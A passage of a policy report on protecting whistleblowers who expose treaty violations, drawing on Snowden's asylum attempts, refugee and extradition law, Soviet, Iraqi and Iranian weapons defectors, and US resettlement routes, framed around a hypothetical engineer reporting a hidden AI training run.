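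President Vladimir Putin said that Snowden could stay in Russia if he stopped leaking secrets that harmed "our American partners". Snowden withdrew his asylum request, then applied again in July. *NSA leaker Snowden requests asylum in Russia* (Isachenkov, 2013) reported that he feared persecution and possibly torture or death. The American attorney general, Eric Holder, replied in a letter to Russia's justice minister that the charges did not carry the death penalty, that the United States would not torture Snowden, and that it would give him a passport valid only for the journey home (Memmott, 2013, *Snowden Wouldn't Face Death Penalty, Holder Tells Russia*). In Holder's view, this removed the grounds for asylum. The blog post *Eric Holder* (emptywheel, 2013) pointed out that Holder had ignored another argument Snowden had made to several governments, that his alleged crime was political.

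Russia gave Snowden temporary asylum on 1 August 2013 and citizenship in September 2022. He still lives in Moscow. In October 2026 his lawyer said that his wife and children were also applying for citizenship, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026).

### A vote for protection that bound nobody

On 29 October 2015 the European Parliament voted by 285 to 281 to call on the European Union's member states to drop any charges against Snowden, protect him and prevent his extradition. The call was part of a longer resolution on mass surveillance, which the European Parliament (2015) adopted by 342 votes to 274.

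No member state offered him protection as a result of the vote. The Parliament cannot instruct national governments on asylum, and The Intercept's *European Parliament Says Snowden Should Be Welcomed in Europe* (2015) called the vote purely symbolic. Winter (2015), in *Snowden gets European support but still remains in limbo*, reported that supporters thought it was more than that. The vote showed that a narrow majority of the members who voted regarded him as a whistleblower. But the charges were American, so the member states had none to drop, and a government that let him in would have faced an immediate American request for his arrest.

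These governments also had reasons to leave him in Moscow. Most were military allies of the United States and shared intelligence with it. In the resolution, the Parliament criticised surveillance in France, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, so it was partly asking governments to shelter a man who had exposed practices similar to their own. It also complained that most member states had shown little urgency in acting on its previous surveillance resolution, from March 2014.

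### Leaving the country and showing a well-founded fear

Refugee law gives some people a claim that does not depend on a government's goodwill. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, as extended by a 1967 protocol, a refugee is someone outside their country of nationality who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group, or political opinion. The person must also be unable, or because of that fear unwilling, to rely on that country's protection. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, publishes a handbook on applying this definition, which national courts often consult but are not bound by.

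Under the handbook, a refugee must be outside their own country, with no exceptions, but need not have fled it. Diplomats and other officials posted abroad have become refugees because of things that happened, or things they did, after they left home. The engineer in the state-run AI programme could therefore travel to a conference on her own passport, report the undeclared data centre from there, and then apply for refugee status. Having a valid passport would not count against her, and she would not have to prove that her government knew her opinions before she left.

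If she left illegally, the penalty for doing so could support her claim. Russia and China both restrict travel by people with access to secrets. Under the handbook, severe punishment for leaving without permission can justify refugee status if the person left for a reason listed in the convention.

A well-founded fear has a subjective and an objective part. The engineer must be afraid, and conditions in her country must support her fear. She can point to what happened to other people in her position, without waiting for her own arrest. A Chinese engineer could cite Shi Tao's ten-year sentence, for example. She would find it harder to show that her government would discover who made the report, unless she made her name public. If the treaty body has kept her identity secret, she might have to explain why that secrecy will not last.

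The United States revoked Snowden's passport, which bears on the last part of the definition. Legal experts quoted in Statewatch's *US attempts to block Edward Snowden are 'bolstering' case for asylum* thought that Washington's efforts to block his applications strengthened his claim. UNHCR's handbook partly supports them, because it treats denying someone a passport as a possible refusal of protection if the country's other citizens would normally get one. But governments do not normally help citizens facing criminal charges travel further away, and the United States had offered him a passport to return home. Losing his passport hurt him in practice more than it helped his asylum claim.

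### Prosecution and persecution

The handbook describes a refugee as a victim of injustice, "not a fugitive from justice". A person who fears only a fair trial and a normal sentence for an ordinary crime is not a refugee. Someone who broke the law for political reasons is generally not a refugee either, if the expected punishment is in line with the country's general law. Almost every country punishes the disclosure of military secrets, so this is the hardest part of the definition for most informants to meet.

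Prosecution can still amount to persecution if the sentence would be excessive or arbitrary, if the charge is a pretext for punishing an opinion, or if the law itself violates human rights standards. The handbook tells officials to consider the applicant's opinions and motive, the nature of the act, the reasons for the prosecution and the law it is based on, and says they may use their own country's law as a yardstick.

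This yardstick could produce very different results for the same person. A German official might notice that German treason law does not punish publicizing a breach of an arms control agreement, and conclude that a country that imprisons someone for this is punishing an opinion. A British official would know that British courts rejected David Shayler's public-interest defence and might see nothing unusual in the prosecution.

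A fair-minded official could have decided Snowden's own asylum claim either way. He faced up to 30 years in prison under a law that does not let a jury consider the public benefit of a disclosure, and Chelsea Manning was sentenced to 35 years within weeks of Snowden's arrival in Russia. But he had disclosed a very large number of documents, the law he was accused of breaking applies to everyone, and other people who leaked to the press have received much shorter sentences than Manning. The engineer's claim would be stronger if she came from China, which has long minimum sentences and closed trials.

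The handbook's rules on deserters suggest another argument. A soldier is not normally a refugee merely because he faces punishment for desertion, but the punishment can count as persecution if he refused to take part in military action that the international community condemns as contrary to basic rules of human conduct. An informant could argue that the same should apply to someone punished for refusing to conceal a treaty violation. The comparison works fairly well for a secret chemical weapons programme but is less convincing for a training run above a computing limit, which few people would call inhumane in itself. A court might also decline to extend the rule from people who refuse to participate to people who disclose secrets.

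### When exposing wrongdoing is a political opinion

Even severe punishment does not qualify a person for refugee status unless it is connected to one of the five grounds in the convention. For an informant, that ground will usually be political opinion, but governments may object that reporting a fact does not express an opinion.

Canada's Federal Court of Appeal rejected a version of this objection in *Klinko v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000). In 1995, Alexander Klinko, a businessman in Ukraine, and five others filed a formal complaint with a regional authority about widespread corruption among officials. He and his family then suffered reprisals and fled to Canada. The refugee board accepted that he had been persecuted but found that it was not for a political opinion, because Ukraine's government also opposed corruption and had convicted some 9,000 officials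 of economic crimes in 1996.

The judges said the board had used the wrong test. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, an opinion is political if it concerns any matter in which "the machinery of state, government, and policy may be engaged", whether or not the government officially agrees with it. The court held that it was political to denounce corruption so widespread that it had become part of the government. It sent the case back to the board, which still had to consider whether Ukraine could protect Klinko or whether he could live safely elsewhere in the country.

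The ruling would help the engineer because her government, too, would claim to agree with her, publicly supporting the treaty while denying the breach. A hidden state programme is at least as clearly a matter of government policy as corruption is. But Klinko had complained to an authority in his own country, and no secrecy law made his complaint a crime. The judgment settles what counts as a political opinion but leaves open whether punishing someone for disclosing a secret is persecution.

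The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a similarly broad view in a Lithuanian case in January 2023. The applicant faced criminal proceedings at home after trying to defend himself by legal means against people who were acting unlawfully and had influence over the state. The migration department believed his account but saw no political opinion in it, according to ELENA Forum's *CJEU*. The judges held that such resistance can count as a political opinion if the persecutors see it as opposition to them.

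The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Chapter 4* explains that Canadian practice also considers the persecutor's point of view. The engineer might think she is correcting a false technical declaration, with no wish to oppose anyone. If her government calls her a traitor for it, it has attributed a political opinion to her, and she can rely on that in her claim.

### Serious crimes and the ban on return

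The convention excludes some people who would otherwise qualify as refugees, including anyone who committed a "serious non-political crime" outside the country of refuge before arriving there. The authorities can apply this exclusion without a conviction if they have serious reasons to believe that the person committed the crime. UNHCR argues for a narrow reading, under which "serious" means a capital crime or a very grave offence, and officials must weigh the crime against the persecution the person fears.

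The handbook treats a crime as political if the person had genuine political motives, the act was closely and directly linked to its political purpose, and the political element outweighed the ordinary criminal one. An act grossly out of proportion to its aim does not meet the last condition. Someone who sold secrets for money would not qualify. Snowden would have had a good answer to the theft charge, since he took the documents to publish them, but an official could still have asked whether he needed to take so many. The engineer would be safer if she carried only what proved the location and size of the training run.

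Another exclusion covers people guilty of acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations. The handbook suggests that only a person in a position of power in a state can commit such acts, so the exclusion would more plausibly apply to the officials who ordered the prohibited training than to an engineer who helped to run it.

Refugees are also protected by non-refoulement, the rule that nobody may be sent back to a country where they face persecution or torture. Article 33 of the convention forbids returning a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened on one of the five grounds. It allows exceptions for a refugee who is a danger to the host country's security, or who has been finally convicted of a particularly serious crime and is a danger to its community. The UN Convention against Torture separately forbids returning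 anyone to a country where they would be in danger of torture, with no exceptions, which is one reason Holder's letter addressed torture so explicitly.

Non-refoulement does not oblige a country to let anyone in from abroad or give them a permanent home. It would have protected Snowden in Norway if Norway had accepted that he was a refugee, but it did not help him get there.

### Extradition and political offences

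Extradition is the formal surrender of a person to another state for trial or punishment. The requesting state usually must show that the act is a crime in both countries. Every country Snowden approached except China and Russia had an extradition treaty with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *Snowden asks 19 more countries for asylum*.

Extradition treaties commonly allow a state to refuse a request if the offence is political. Lawyers usually class treason and espionage as purely political offences because they are directed only at the state. An ordinary crime, such as theft or assault, can also count as political if the person committed it in a political struggle, but courts differ greatly on how closely the crime must be connected to the struggle. Some newer treaties narrow the exception, mainly because of terrorism.

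Snowden's Espionage Act charges fit the exception well. The charge of stealing government property was more dangerous to him, since a court could treat it as ordinary theft and allow extradition on that charge alone. Under the rule of speciality, the United States could then generally have tried him only for the theft. This is a real safeguard, but he could still have faced up to ten years in prison. Any government that wants an informant back has the same incentive to add a charge for an ordinary crime.

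The Norwegian branch of the writers' organisation PEN awarded Snowden its 2016 Carl von Ossietzky prize for freedom of expression, and he sued the Norwegian state for an assurance that it would not extradite him if he came to Oslo. According to the law firm Peters & Peters' *MPs vote in favour of giving Snowden asylum in the EU* (2015), the American embassy had already asked Norway to return him by refusing him entry, deporting him or using "other legal means", and had later asked it to arrest and extradite him under a 1977 treaty.

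The Oslo District Court refused to guarantee that Snowden would not be extradited because Norwegian law requires an extradition request before anyone can assess the case, JURIST's *Norway court refuses to guarantee Snowden won’t be extradited* (2016) reported. Norwegian PEN's *Supreme Court rejects Edward Snowden’s lawsuit for safe passage to Norway* explains that the embassy's letters did not count as a formal request. In November 2016 the Supreme Court agreed that the justice ministry did not have to decide in advance, according to Reuters' *Norway's supreme court rejects Edward Snowden extradition lawsuit*.

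Courts have good reasons to avoid hypothetical cases, since the charges and the evidence may change before a request arrives. But this meant Snowden could find out whether Norway would extradite him only by going there and risking arrest. He stayed in Moscow, and PEN planned to take the prize to him.

### Why an embassy is a poor substitute

An informant who cannot cross the border might enter a foreign embassy. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the local police may not go in without permission. But the embassy is still on the host country's territory, so according to UNHCR's handbook, an informant sheltering there has not left their country and cannot be a refugee under the 1951 convention.

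Latin America is the main exception. Countries there have long sheltered political fugitives in embassies, and several have accepted a 1954 treaty under which the embassy's government decides whether the offence is political and the host government must normally let the person leave safely. Outside that system, the host government can wait for the person to come out. Ecuador let Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, into its London embassy in 2012. Britain did not recognise this form of asylum and refused him safe passage to Ecuador. He stayed for almost seven years, until a new Ecuadorian government withdrew its protection and invited the police in.

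If the engineer took refuge in an embassy in her own capital, she could therefore be confined there indefinitely, and her government would learn who she was. An embassy might be useful for a short, secret conversation about a visa if she could visit unnoticed, though people in secret programmes often need permission even for that.

### Refuge with a rival

Critics object that a whistleblower who accepts protection from a rival state loses credibility and gives that state leverage over them. The HKS Student Review article argues that Snowden's residence in Russia increased tension between two nuclear powers and allowed the United States to discredit him as a Russian asset. In July 2026 the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal (2026) called him a convenient trophy for the Kremlin.

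There is good evidence that asylum gives the host government leverage. A person whose right to stay depends on one government will think carefully before criticising it. Putin's first condition for letting Snowden stay was about what Snowden could publish. DW's *US: No Snowden death penalty* reports that the Russian and American security services discussed Snowden's future while he was still at the airport, although Putin also said that Russia never handed anyone over.

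Russian citizenship made Snowden more secure, because Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of citizens. But it also brought him under Russia's treason law and would make asylum elsewhere more difficult. Under the refugee convention, a person with two nationalities must normally show a well-founded fear of persecution in both countries. If Snowden now asked Germany for refugee status, he would have to show this for Russia as well as the United States.

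The claim about credibility is weaker. Snowden had given his documents to journalists before he reached Russia, so living there could not change what they contained. He also seems to have ended up there only because the United States had revoked his passport, so he could not travel on from Moscow. Living in Moscow may have made people doubt his motives, but this affected his reputation far more than his evidence.

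An informant with less documentary evidence would suffer more. If the engineer's report rested mainly on her own word, a government accused of hiding a training run could call her a foreign agent and cite her place of asylum as evidence. That claim could be persuasive under an AI treaty between rivals, where the government most eager to shelter her might also gain most from her report. A third country with no direct stake would be a better host, but Snowden's experience suggests such countries are reluctant to volunteer, since they gain little and risk a quarrel with a powerful state.

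### What a promise made in advance would add

HKS Student Review proposes that an international panel examine prosecutions of whistleblowers, and that UNHCR speed up asylum for those the panel supports. This would make it easier to distinguish prosecution from persecution and give neutral countries a decision to cite when another government complained. But the panel would act only after a prosecution had begun, when the whistleblower might already be in prison. It would also operate under the UN Convention against Corruption, which is poorly suited to treaty violations.

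A country could do more by committing in advance to protect people who report violations. Its parliament could pass a law that treats honestly reporting a serious treaty violation to the treaty's inspectors as acting on a political opinion, and not as a serious non-political crime. The law could also forbid extradition for the disclosure and for ordinary charges based on the same conduct, such as theft of the documents. This would settle the most uncertain points in the engineer's refugee claim. A statute would also be harder to abandon under diplomatic pressure than a minister's assurance.

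She would also need an answer before she took the risk, and Snowden could not get one from Norway. A foreign official could consider her case in secret, give her a conditional decision, and issue a visa and a travel document for her and her family. France's temporary documents show that issuing such papers is possible under existing practice. If several countries took part, she could choose among them, and no single host would have as much power over her as Russia had over Snowden.

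Governments would reasonably worry about creating a route for spies and fantasists. They could make the promise depend on her evidence being genuine and on her having disclosed no more than necessary, but she might then have to commit the crime of disclosure to show that she qualifies. She could reduce the risk by first describing her job and the type of violation in general terms, and handing over the details only after she had left the country. Under China's broad definition of intelligence, however, even the general description could be an offence.

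The host's promise of protection would also have to hold if the inspectors found nothing. Her government might have moved the chips before the inspectors arrived, and a host that then withdrew its protection would be sending her back to be tried for a true report.

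## Resettled insiders from secret weapons programmes

In October 1989 the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence officers confirmed his identity and flew him to England within hours. Edward Snowden spent more than five weeks in a Moscow airport while most of the governments he had approached turned him away. Pasechnik had an easier time because he was already in a friendly third country and was offering Britain the secrets of its main adversary.

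Pasechnik also received resettlement, which provides an income and, if necessary, a new identity, as well as the right to stay. He and his colleague Ken Alibek, who left three years later, are the clearest examples of resettlement working. Two other weapons insiders, Hussein Kamel of Iraq and Shahram Amiri of Iran, reached safety abroad and then went home, where their governments had them killed.

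### Pasechnik, Alibek and the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union had joined it, but in the mid-1970s began building a huge research organisation called Biopreparat under the pretence that its work was civilian. Pasechnik directed one of its four main research institutes, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that he described a network of secret laboratories working on anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. He also said that some of the work involved new, genetically engineered germs.

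The convention has no treaty body, so Pasechnik could not have taken his evidence to international inspectors. Any response depended on the British and American governments, which at first did very little. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet documents to trace both sides' decisions. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the programme when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The two leaders had other urgent problems, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power.

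The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter again over the next two months. On 1 August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Officials had drafted that answer for him in Zaikov's office. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

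Moscow acknowledged the programme only after Boris Yeltsin became president of Russia, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). Yeltsin also admitted that military research had caused a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials had blamed on tainted meat. These admissions came in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik reached Britain. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Yeltsin could blame his predecessors. But Hoffman found that Russian officials kept obstructing foreign inquiries.

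Pasechnik's evidence allowed Britain and the United States to move from ten years of suspicion about Sverdlovsk to a specific protest, and then to visits they would probably not have got without him. It did not force the Soviet government to confess.

His departure also warned the Soviet government. Officials realised within weeks that he could expose them and began preparing for questions. They had about 14 months to get the laboratories ready for visitors. If the engineer in the state-run AI programme disappeared from work, her government would be warned too. It could move chips out of an undeclared data centre, or start a permitted training run on them, in much less than 14 months.

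Alibek knew far more about the organisation as a whole. Alibek (1999) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* that he had been Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years, responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He said Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's staff, which implies a total below 64,000. That is consistent with the estimate of perhaps 60,000 that The Independent attributed to the American smallpox expert Donald Henderson. Alibek writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the work.

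But Alibek arrived in late 1992, after Yeltsin's first admissions, so he added detail about a violation that Russia had already partly conceded. Even he had gaps in his knowledge, because Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances needed to follow the highest decisions about the programme. Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories to check what was happening there. A less senior insider like the engineer would know less about who had approved her project and why.

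After telling what they knew, both men found legitimate work in biological defence, where they could use what they had learned while making weapons. Pasechnik spent years talking to British intelligence from a safe house and later worked at a research centre at Porton Down. His name did not appear in the British press until The Spectator (1993) published it. He died in 2001 at 64. Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, brought his family with him. The CIA questioned him for about a year, and he changed his name. By 1999 he was chief scientist at an American company, and Congress wanted his advice.

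### Hussein Kamel's return to Baghdad

Hussein Kamel was an informant but hardly a whistleblower. He had run Iraq's weapons programmes, had helped to crush the Kurds and was married to a daughter of the country's ruler, Saddam Hussein. In August 1995, after a family feud, he drove to Jordan with his brother, who was married to another of Saddam's daughters, and both men's wives and children. He hoped to replace Saddam as Iraq's ruler.

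UN inspectors were already working in Iraq, because the Security Council had ordered the country to disarm after the 1991 Gulf War. Jordan let them question Kamel within weeks. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the UN commission's record of the interview, he spoke for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. He confirmed that Iraq had hidden a site for developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and said it had kept blueprints for missiles and two launchers. But he insisted that Iraq had destroyed all its missiles and that "nothing remained" of its biological weapons.

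Kamel's departure was at least as useful as his answers. When the inspectors asked him about a crash programme, begun in August 1990, to build a bomb from reactor fuel, he said it was untrue, although the Iraqi government had just admitted to it. Asia Times (2003) reports that within days Iraq handed over documents showing that the programme had existed. The government apparently assumed that Kamel would reveal everything and wanted to disclose it first. An informant can thus lead a government to reveal the truth even while getting parts of it wrong, provided the government does not know how much the informant has said.

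Kamel also had no control over how others used his words. President George W. Bush and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited him when they argued for war in 2002 and 2003, as Democracy Now! reported. They left out his statement that the biological weapons were gone.

Fedarko (1996) writes in *Dead on Arrival* that the Iraqi opposition in Jordan ignored Kamel, whom it considered a war criminal, and that King Hussein moved the families from a palace to modest rooms near the airport. Saddam's daughters, with assurances from their mother in Baghdad, begged their husbands to seek forgiveness. By February 1996 Kamel was telling a French news agency that conditions in Iraq had greatly improved, according to a captured Iraqi file (*Report written by General Husayn Kamil Hasan requesting permission to return*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1996).

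Saddam pardoned both men, and they went home. According to some accounts, his government had also threatened to kill their relatives unless they came back. Within two days of their return, state television announced that Saddam's daughters had divorced the two men. A day later, the official news agency said that angry clansmen had stormed the house and killed Kamel, his brother, his father and a younger sibling. The American broadcaster PBS reports that Kamel's sister and her children were also killed.

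Kamel had taken his wife and children with him, as defectors are usually advised to do. But he had betrayed his wife's parents, and his father and sister were still within Saddam's reach.

### Shahram Amiri and the family in Iran

Shahram Amiri worked on radiation detection in Iran. He disappeared in 2009 during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia and reappeared in 2010 in online videos from the United States. In one, he said American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him. In another, he said he wanted to study for a doctorate. American officials said he had come willingly and that the CIA had paid him $5 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, money he left behind when he went home, according to The Jordan Times' *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery* (2016). His wife and young son had stayed in Iran.

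Officials greeted Amiri with flowers in Tehran on 15 July 2010. His mother told the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran that the authorities arrested him a week after he arrived and held him for six years (*Mother of Executed Iranian Scientist Describes Last Visit With Son*, 2016). They hanged him on 3 August 2016 for passing secrets to the United States. His family thought he had received a ten-year sentence.

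It is still unclear why Amiri left Iran and why he went back. The secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said he was free to go, and he left, so he was probably not a prisoner by July 2010. That does not prove he arrived willingly a year earlier. He repeated the kidnapping story in Tehran, where he had strong reason to do so, and the CIA had its own reason to call him a volunteer. His mother denies that he had any secrets to give, and nothing made public shows that he set out to report a treaty violation.

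If Amiri did defect, he most likely returned because of his family. Snopes (2016) quotes a New York Times account that he desperately missed his son. HaghighatNejad (2016) writes in *Shahram Amiri Is Executed, Taking His Secrets to the Grave* that Iran may have threatened the family, though Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) notes that nobody has established this.

The authorities controlled his relatives. His mother said the Intelligence Ministry first told them to keep quiet about his disappearance, then after six months sent them by minibus to protest outside the Saudi embassy. During his imprisonment, officials kept promising that he would soon be free, so she stayed silent. The authorities detained his father for a time after he talked to foreign reporters.

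Alibek took his family with him and stayed away, while Amiri left his behind and later returned. Four famous cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs, particularly since a successful resettlement may never become public. Whatever the frequency, relatives who stay behind are in danger, because a government that cannot reach an informant abroad can still act against the informant's parents at home without breaking any other country's law.

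### American quotas for useful foreigners

British officials could decide about Pasechnik in an afternoon. American law has standing routes for such people, each with a numerical limit:

| Route | Who qualifies | Limit | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 | People whose admission serves national security or the intelligence mission | 100 a year | Immediate family, counted within the limit |
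| S visa, created in 1994 | People with critical information about criminal organisations or terrorism | 200 a year for crime, 50 for terrorism | Spouse, children and parents, outside the limit |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 | Weapons and high-technology experts from the former Soviet Union | 750 in total, raised to 950 in 2002 | Spouse and children, outside the limit |
| Iraqi scientists bills of 2002 and 2003 | People with reliable information about Iraq's weapons programmes | 500 in total | Families included |

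The CIA route would suit a foreign engineer best. She would receive permanent residence even if she broke the usual immigration rules, and she would not have to prove persecution, as a refugee must. The director of the CIA, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service all have to agree. Relatives count towards the limit, so 100 places might cover only 25 informants with families of four, which is probably enough because such informants are rare. The test is whether the informant is useful to the United States, so an engineer from a country that Washington did not want to offend could fail it, however serious the violation she had found.

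The S visa is a poor fit for an insider who reports her government's hidden data centre and can never safely go home, although researchers have proposed offering it to AI whistleblowers. It is meant for informants on criminal organisations or terrorism, and a foreign government's data centre is neither. Prosecutors might still want her as a witness if the chips inside had been smuggled out of the United States, but a law enforcement agency would have to apply for her. The visa lasts at most three years, and she would have to give up most of her rights to contest any deportation begun before she got permanent residence.

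Congress passed the 1992 act because it feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to other governments. To qualify, scientists needed expertise but did not have to reveal anything, and they could immigrate without first finding an American employer.

Senator Joe Biden's Iraqi scientists bill did ask for information. The Senate passed it in November 2002, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. Biden reintroduced it in early 2003. The invasion of Iraq began that March, and the bill never became law. The United States therefore had no visa designed for the Iraqi scientists it was urging to leave their country. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, officials did offer scientists and their families something like a witness protection programme.

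### The offer in Resolution 1441

Paragraph 5 of Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, allowed UN inspectors to interview Iraqis in private, inside or outside the country, and to help them and their families travel. Few other binding international texts have gone so far to protect weapons-programme insiders.

Nobody left Iraq under this offer. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, never asked anyone to go. On 7 March 2003 its chairman, Blix (2003), said in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that it intended to make such requests shortly. The inspectors left Iraq 11 days later. According to the *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (IAEA, 2003), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear side, had only just settled where interviews abroad could take place,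 whom to invite and what guarantees of asylum they would need. Working out these details took almost the entire period of inspections.

Private interviews inside Iraq give some idea of how people would have responded. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) says that the commission asked 28 people to be interviewed without a government observer and that all of them refused at first. By the end, 14 of the 54 people it asked had given private interviews, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). The nuclear inspectors interviewed 17 people, who at first wanted an Iraqi official present. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for a tape recording, presumably so they could prove to their government what they had said. Only two spoke in private without a recording.

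Fear was an obvious reason to refuse. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had claimed Saddam ordered the killing of scientists who cooperated, along with their families. Powell told the Security Council that Iraq would treat anyone who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. Both men were making the case for war, and much of what their government said about Iraq's weapons was wrong. But Iraqi scientists had reason to be afraid whether or not these claims were true, because they knew that Hussein Kamel had defected and been killed after he returned to Iraq.

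The procedure made the danger worse because the Iraqi government knew about the inspectors' requests. In January it promised to "encourage" people to accept, and it told UNMOVIC when three of them had changed their minds. An offer that reaches an insider through her own government is no use to her if she wants to expose that government. Half of the 14 private interviews took place in the first week of March, after the authorities had become more cooperative, so the interviewees may have been following new instructions.

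Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, wanted assurances that scientists interviewed abroad could either obtain asylum or return safely (IAEA 2002). Other governments could grant asylum, but they could not guarantee a safe return. Kamel had gone home with a pardon from Saddam himself and was killed days later.

Some American officials thought the inspectors should take scientists out of Iraq by force. Blix replied that his team would not abduct anyone and was "not serving as a defection agency", Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists*. On 19 December, Blix told the Security Council that inspectors could not take anyone out of Iraq without that person's consent, according to his *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002). He was right to require consent, because a scientist taken by force has little reason to tell the truth, and relatives left behind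 would suffer for a choice the scientist never made.

Some people would also have refused a completely safe offer. According to Dawn, one scientist, whose home the inspectors had searched, told reporters that Iraqis would rather be "beggars in our own country than kings abroad". He probably could not have safely said anything else in Baghdad, but many people in freer countries would agree with him.

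Many of them may also have stayed silent because they had nothing to reveal. The nuclear inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme, and after the invasion American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Treating a refusal to talk as a sign of guilt would have been a mistake, and inspectors under an AI treaty could make the same mistake about engineers who decline to meet them.

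### What a resettlement offer would need

The engineer would first have to leave her country. Pasechnik left on an authorised trip, and she might be able to leave for a conference or a family holiday. If the host had not approved her case in advance, the host would need an official who could decide within hours, as the British did for Pasechnik. She should also tell the host enough beforehand for inspectors to act as soon as she has left, although that first contact could itself be a crime.

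Her family is the hardest part. If she took her husband, children and parents to a technical conference, the security service would notice. If she left them behind, she could end up in Amiri's position. Her relatives could travel separately over several months, but she would have to tell at least some of them why, or deceive them. The host should also be willing to take parents and siblings, because the usual legal definition of a family leaves out some of the people Kamel's killers reached. For anyone who stays, the host can do little beyond keeping the informant's name secret and making diplomatic protests.

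Amiri's decision to abandon $5 million suggests that money alone would not be enough. Kamel's misery in Jordan came more from losing his status and being unwanted than from a lack of money. The engineer would need work, company and some way of hearing from home long after intelligence officers had finished with her. She could probably find a well-paid job more easily than a weapons scientist. But if she joined the host's own AI programme, her government would say that the host had bought an expert under cover of enforcing a treaty. Working for the treaty body, or on the safety and monitoring of AI models, would avoid much of that suspicion.

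Promised rewards can also attract false testimony. An Iraqi seeking asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and American leaders then cited them as a reason for war.

She would also need protection for life. In 2018 Russian agents used Novichok, the nerve agent that Vil Mirzayanov had exposed, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. He was living under his own name in Salisbury, England. He survived, but a local woman who came across the poison later died. A new identity might have helped him, but the engineer might have to testify in public if her government denied everything, which would make a new identity difficult to keep.

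All of this depends on a host country that will accept a quarrel with the engineer's government. Britain and the United States were already rivals of the Soviet Union, so taking in its scientists did them little harm. Jordan bordered Iraq, and it became less welcoming to Kamel within months. The country most willing to shelter the engineer would therefore probably be a rival of her own, and it might keep quiet about her evidence for diplomatic reasons, as Bush did at Malta. Before handing anything over, she could ask it to promise in writing that the treaty's inspectors could question her directly, as Jordan allowed inspectors to question Kamel.

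## Treaty clauses that protect people who report violations

The Security Council made its 2002 offer to Iraqi weapons scientists during a crisis, and the offer applied only to Iraq. Since the 1940s, scientists and lawyers have proposed a disarmament treaty that would give informants lasting protection from the day it took effect. The most detailed draft would have overruled national secrecy laws. Governments have not adopted it, but many have accepted narrower clauses against reprisals in treaties on torture, the environment and corruption.

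### The duty to report, from Szilard to Rotblat

In March 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, drafted a memorandum for President Franklin Roosevelt on controlling nuclear weapons after the war. He recalled that during Germany's secret rearmament, German courts had given heavy sentences to people who told Allied inspectors about breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty had not required Germany to repeal its espionage law. Szilard wanted inspectors to be able to ask physicists and engineers everywhere for information, but only if someone could guarantee their families' safety. He published the idea in a 1946 essay, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton University workshop.

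In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) set out a fuller plan, which he called "inspection by the people". He reasoned that arms production needs too many workers to stay secret. Devastating a large country would take 200 to 400 large missiles, and each required about 400,000 hours of labour. At 2,000 hours a year, that came to 40,000 to 80,000 years of work, and any worker could reveal the project. The engineer in the state-run AI programme would have far fewer colleagues who might reveal it.

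Under Melman's plan, the treaty would require every citizen to report violations to the international inspectors. The inspectors would automatically protect anyone who did, if necessary by helping that person move abroad. They would also publish a postal address and test the mail by constantly sending themselves letters from all over the country. If letters disappeared or showed signs of tampering, the inspectors would know that someone was intercepting reports.

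The sociologist William Evan organised polls for the study in six countries. The figures are percentages of the population:

| Country | Favoured worldwide weapons inspection | Favoured a duty to report secret weapons work | Would report it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Britain | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 78 | 71 | 63 |
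| Japan | 91 | 80 | 83 |

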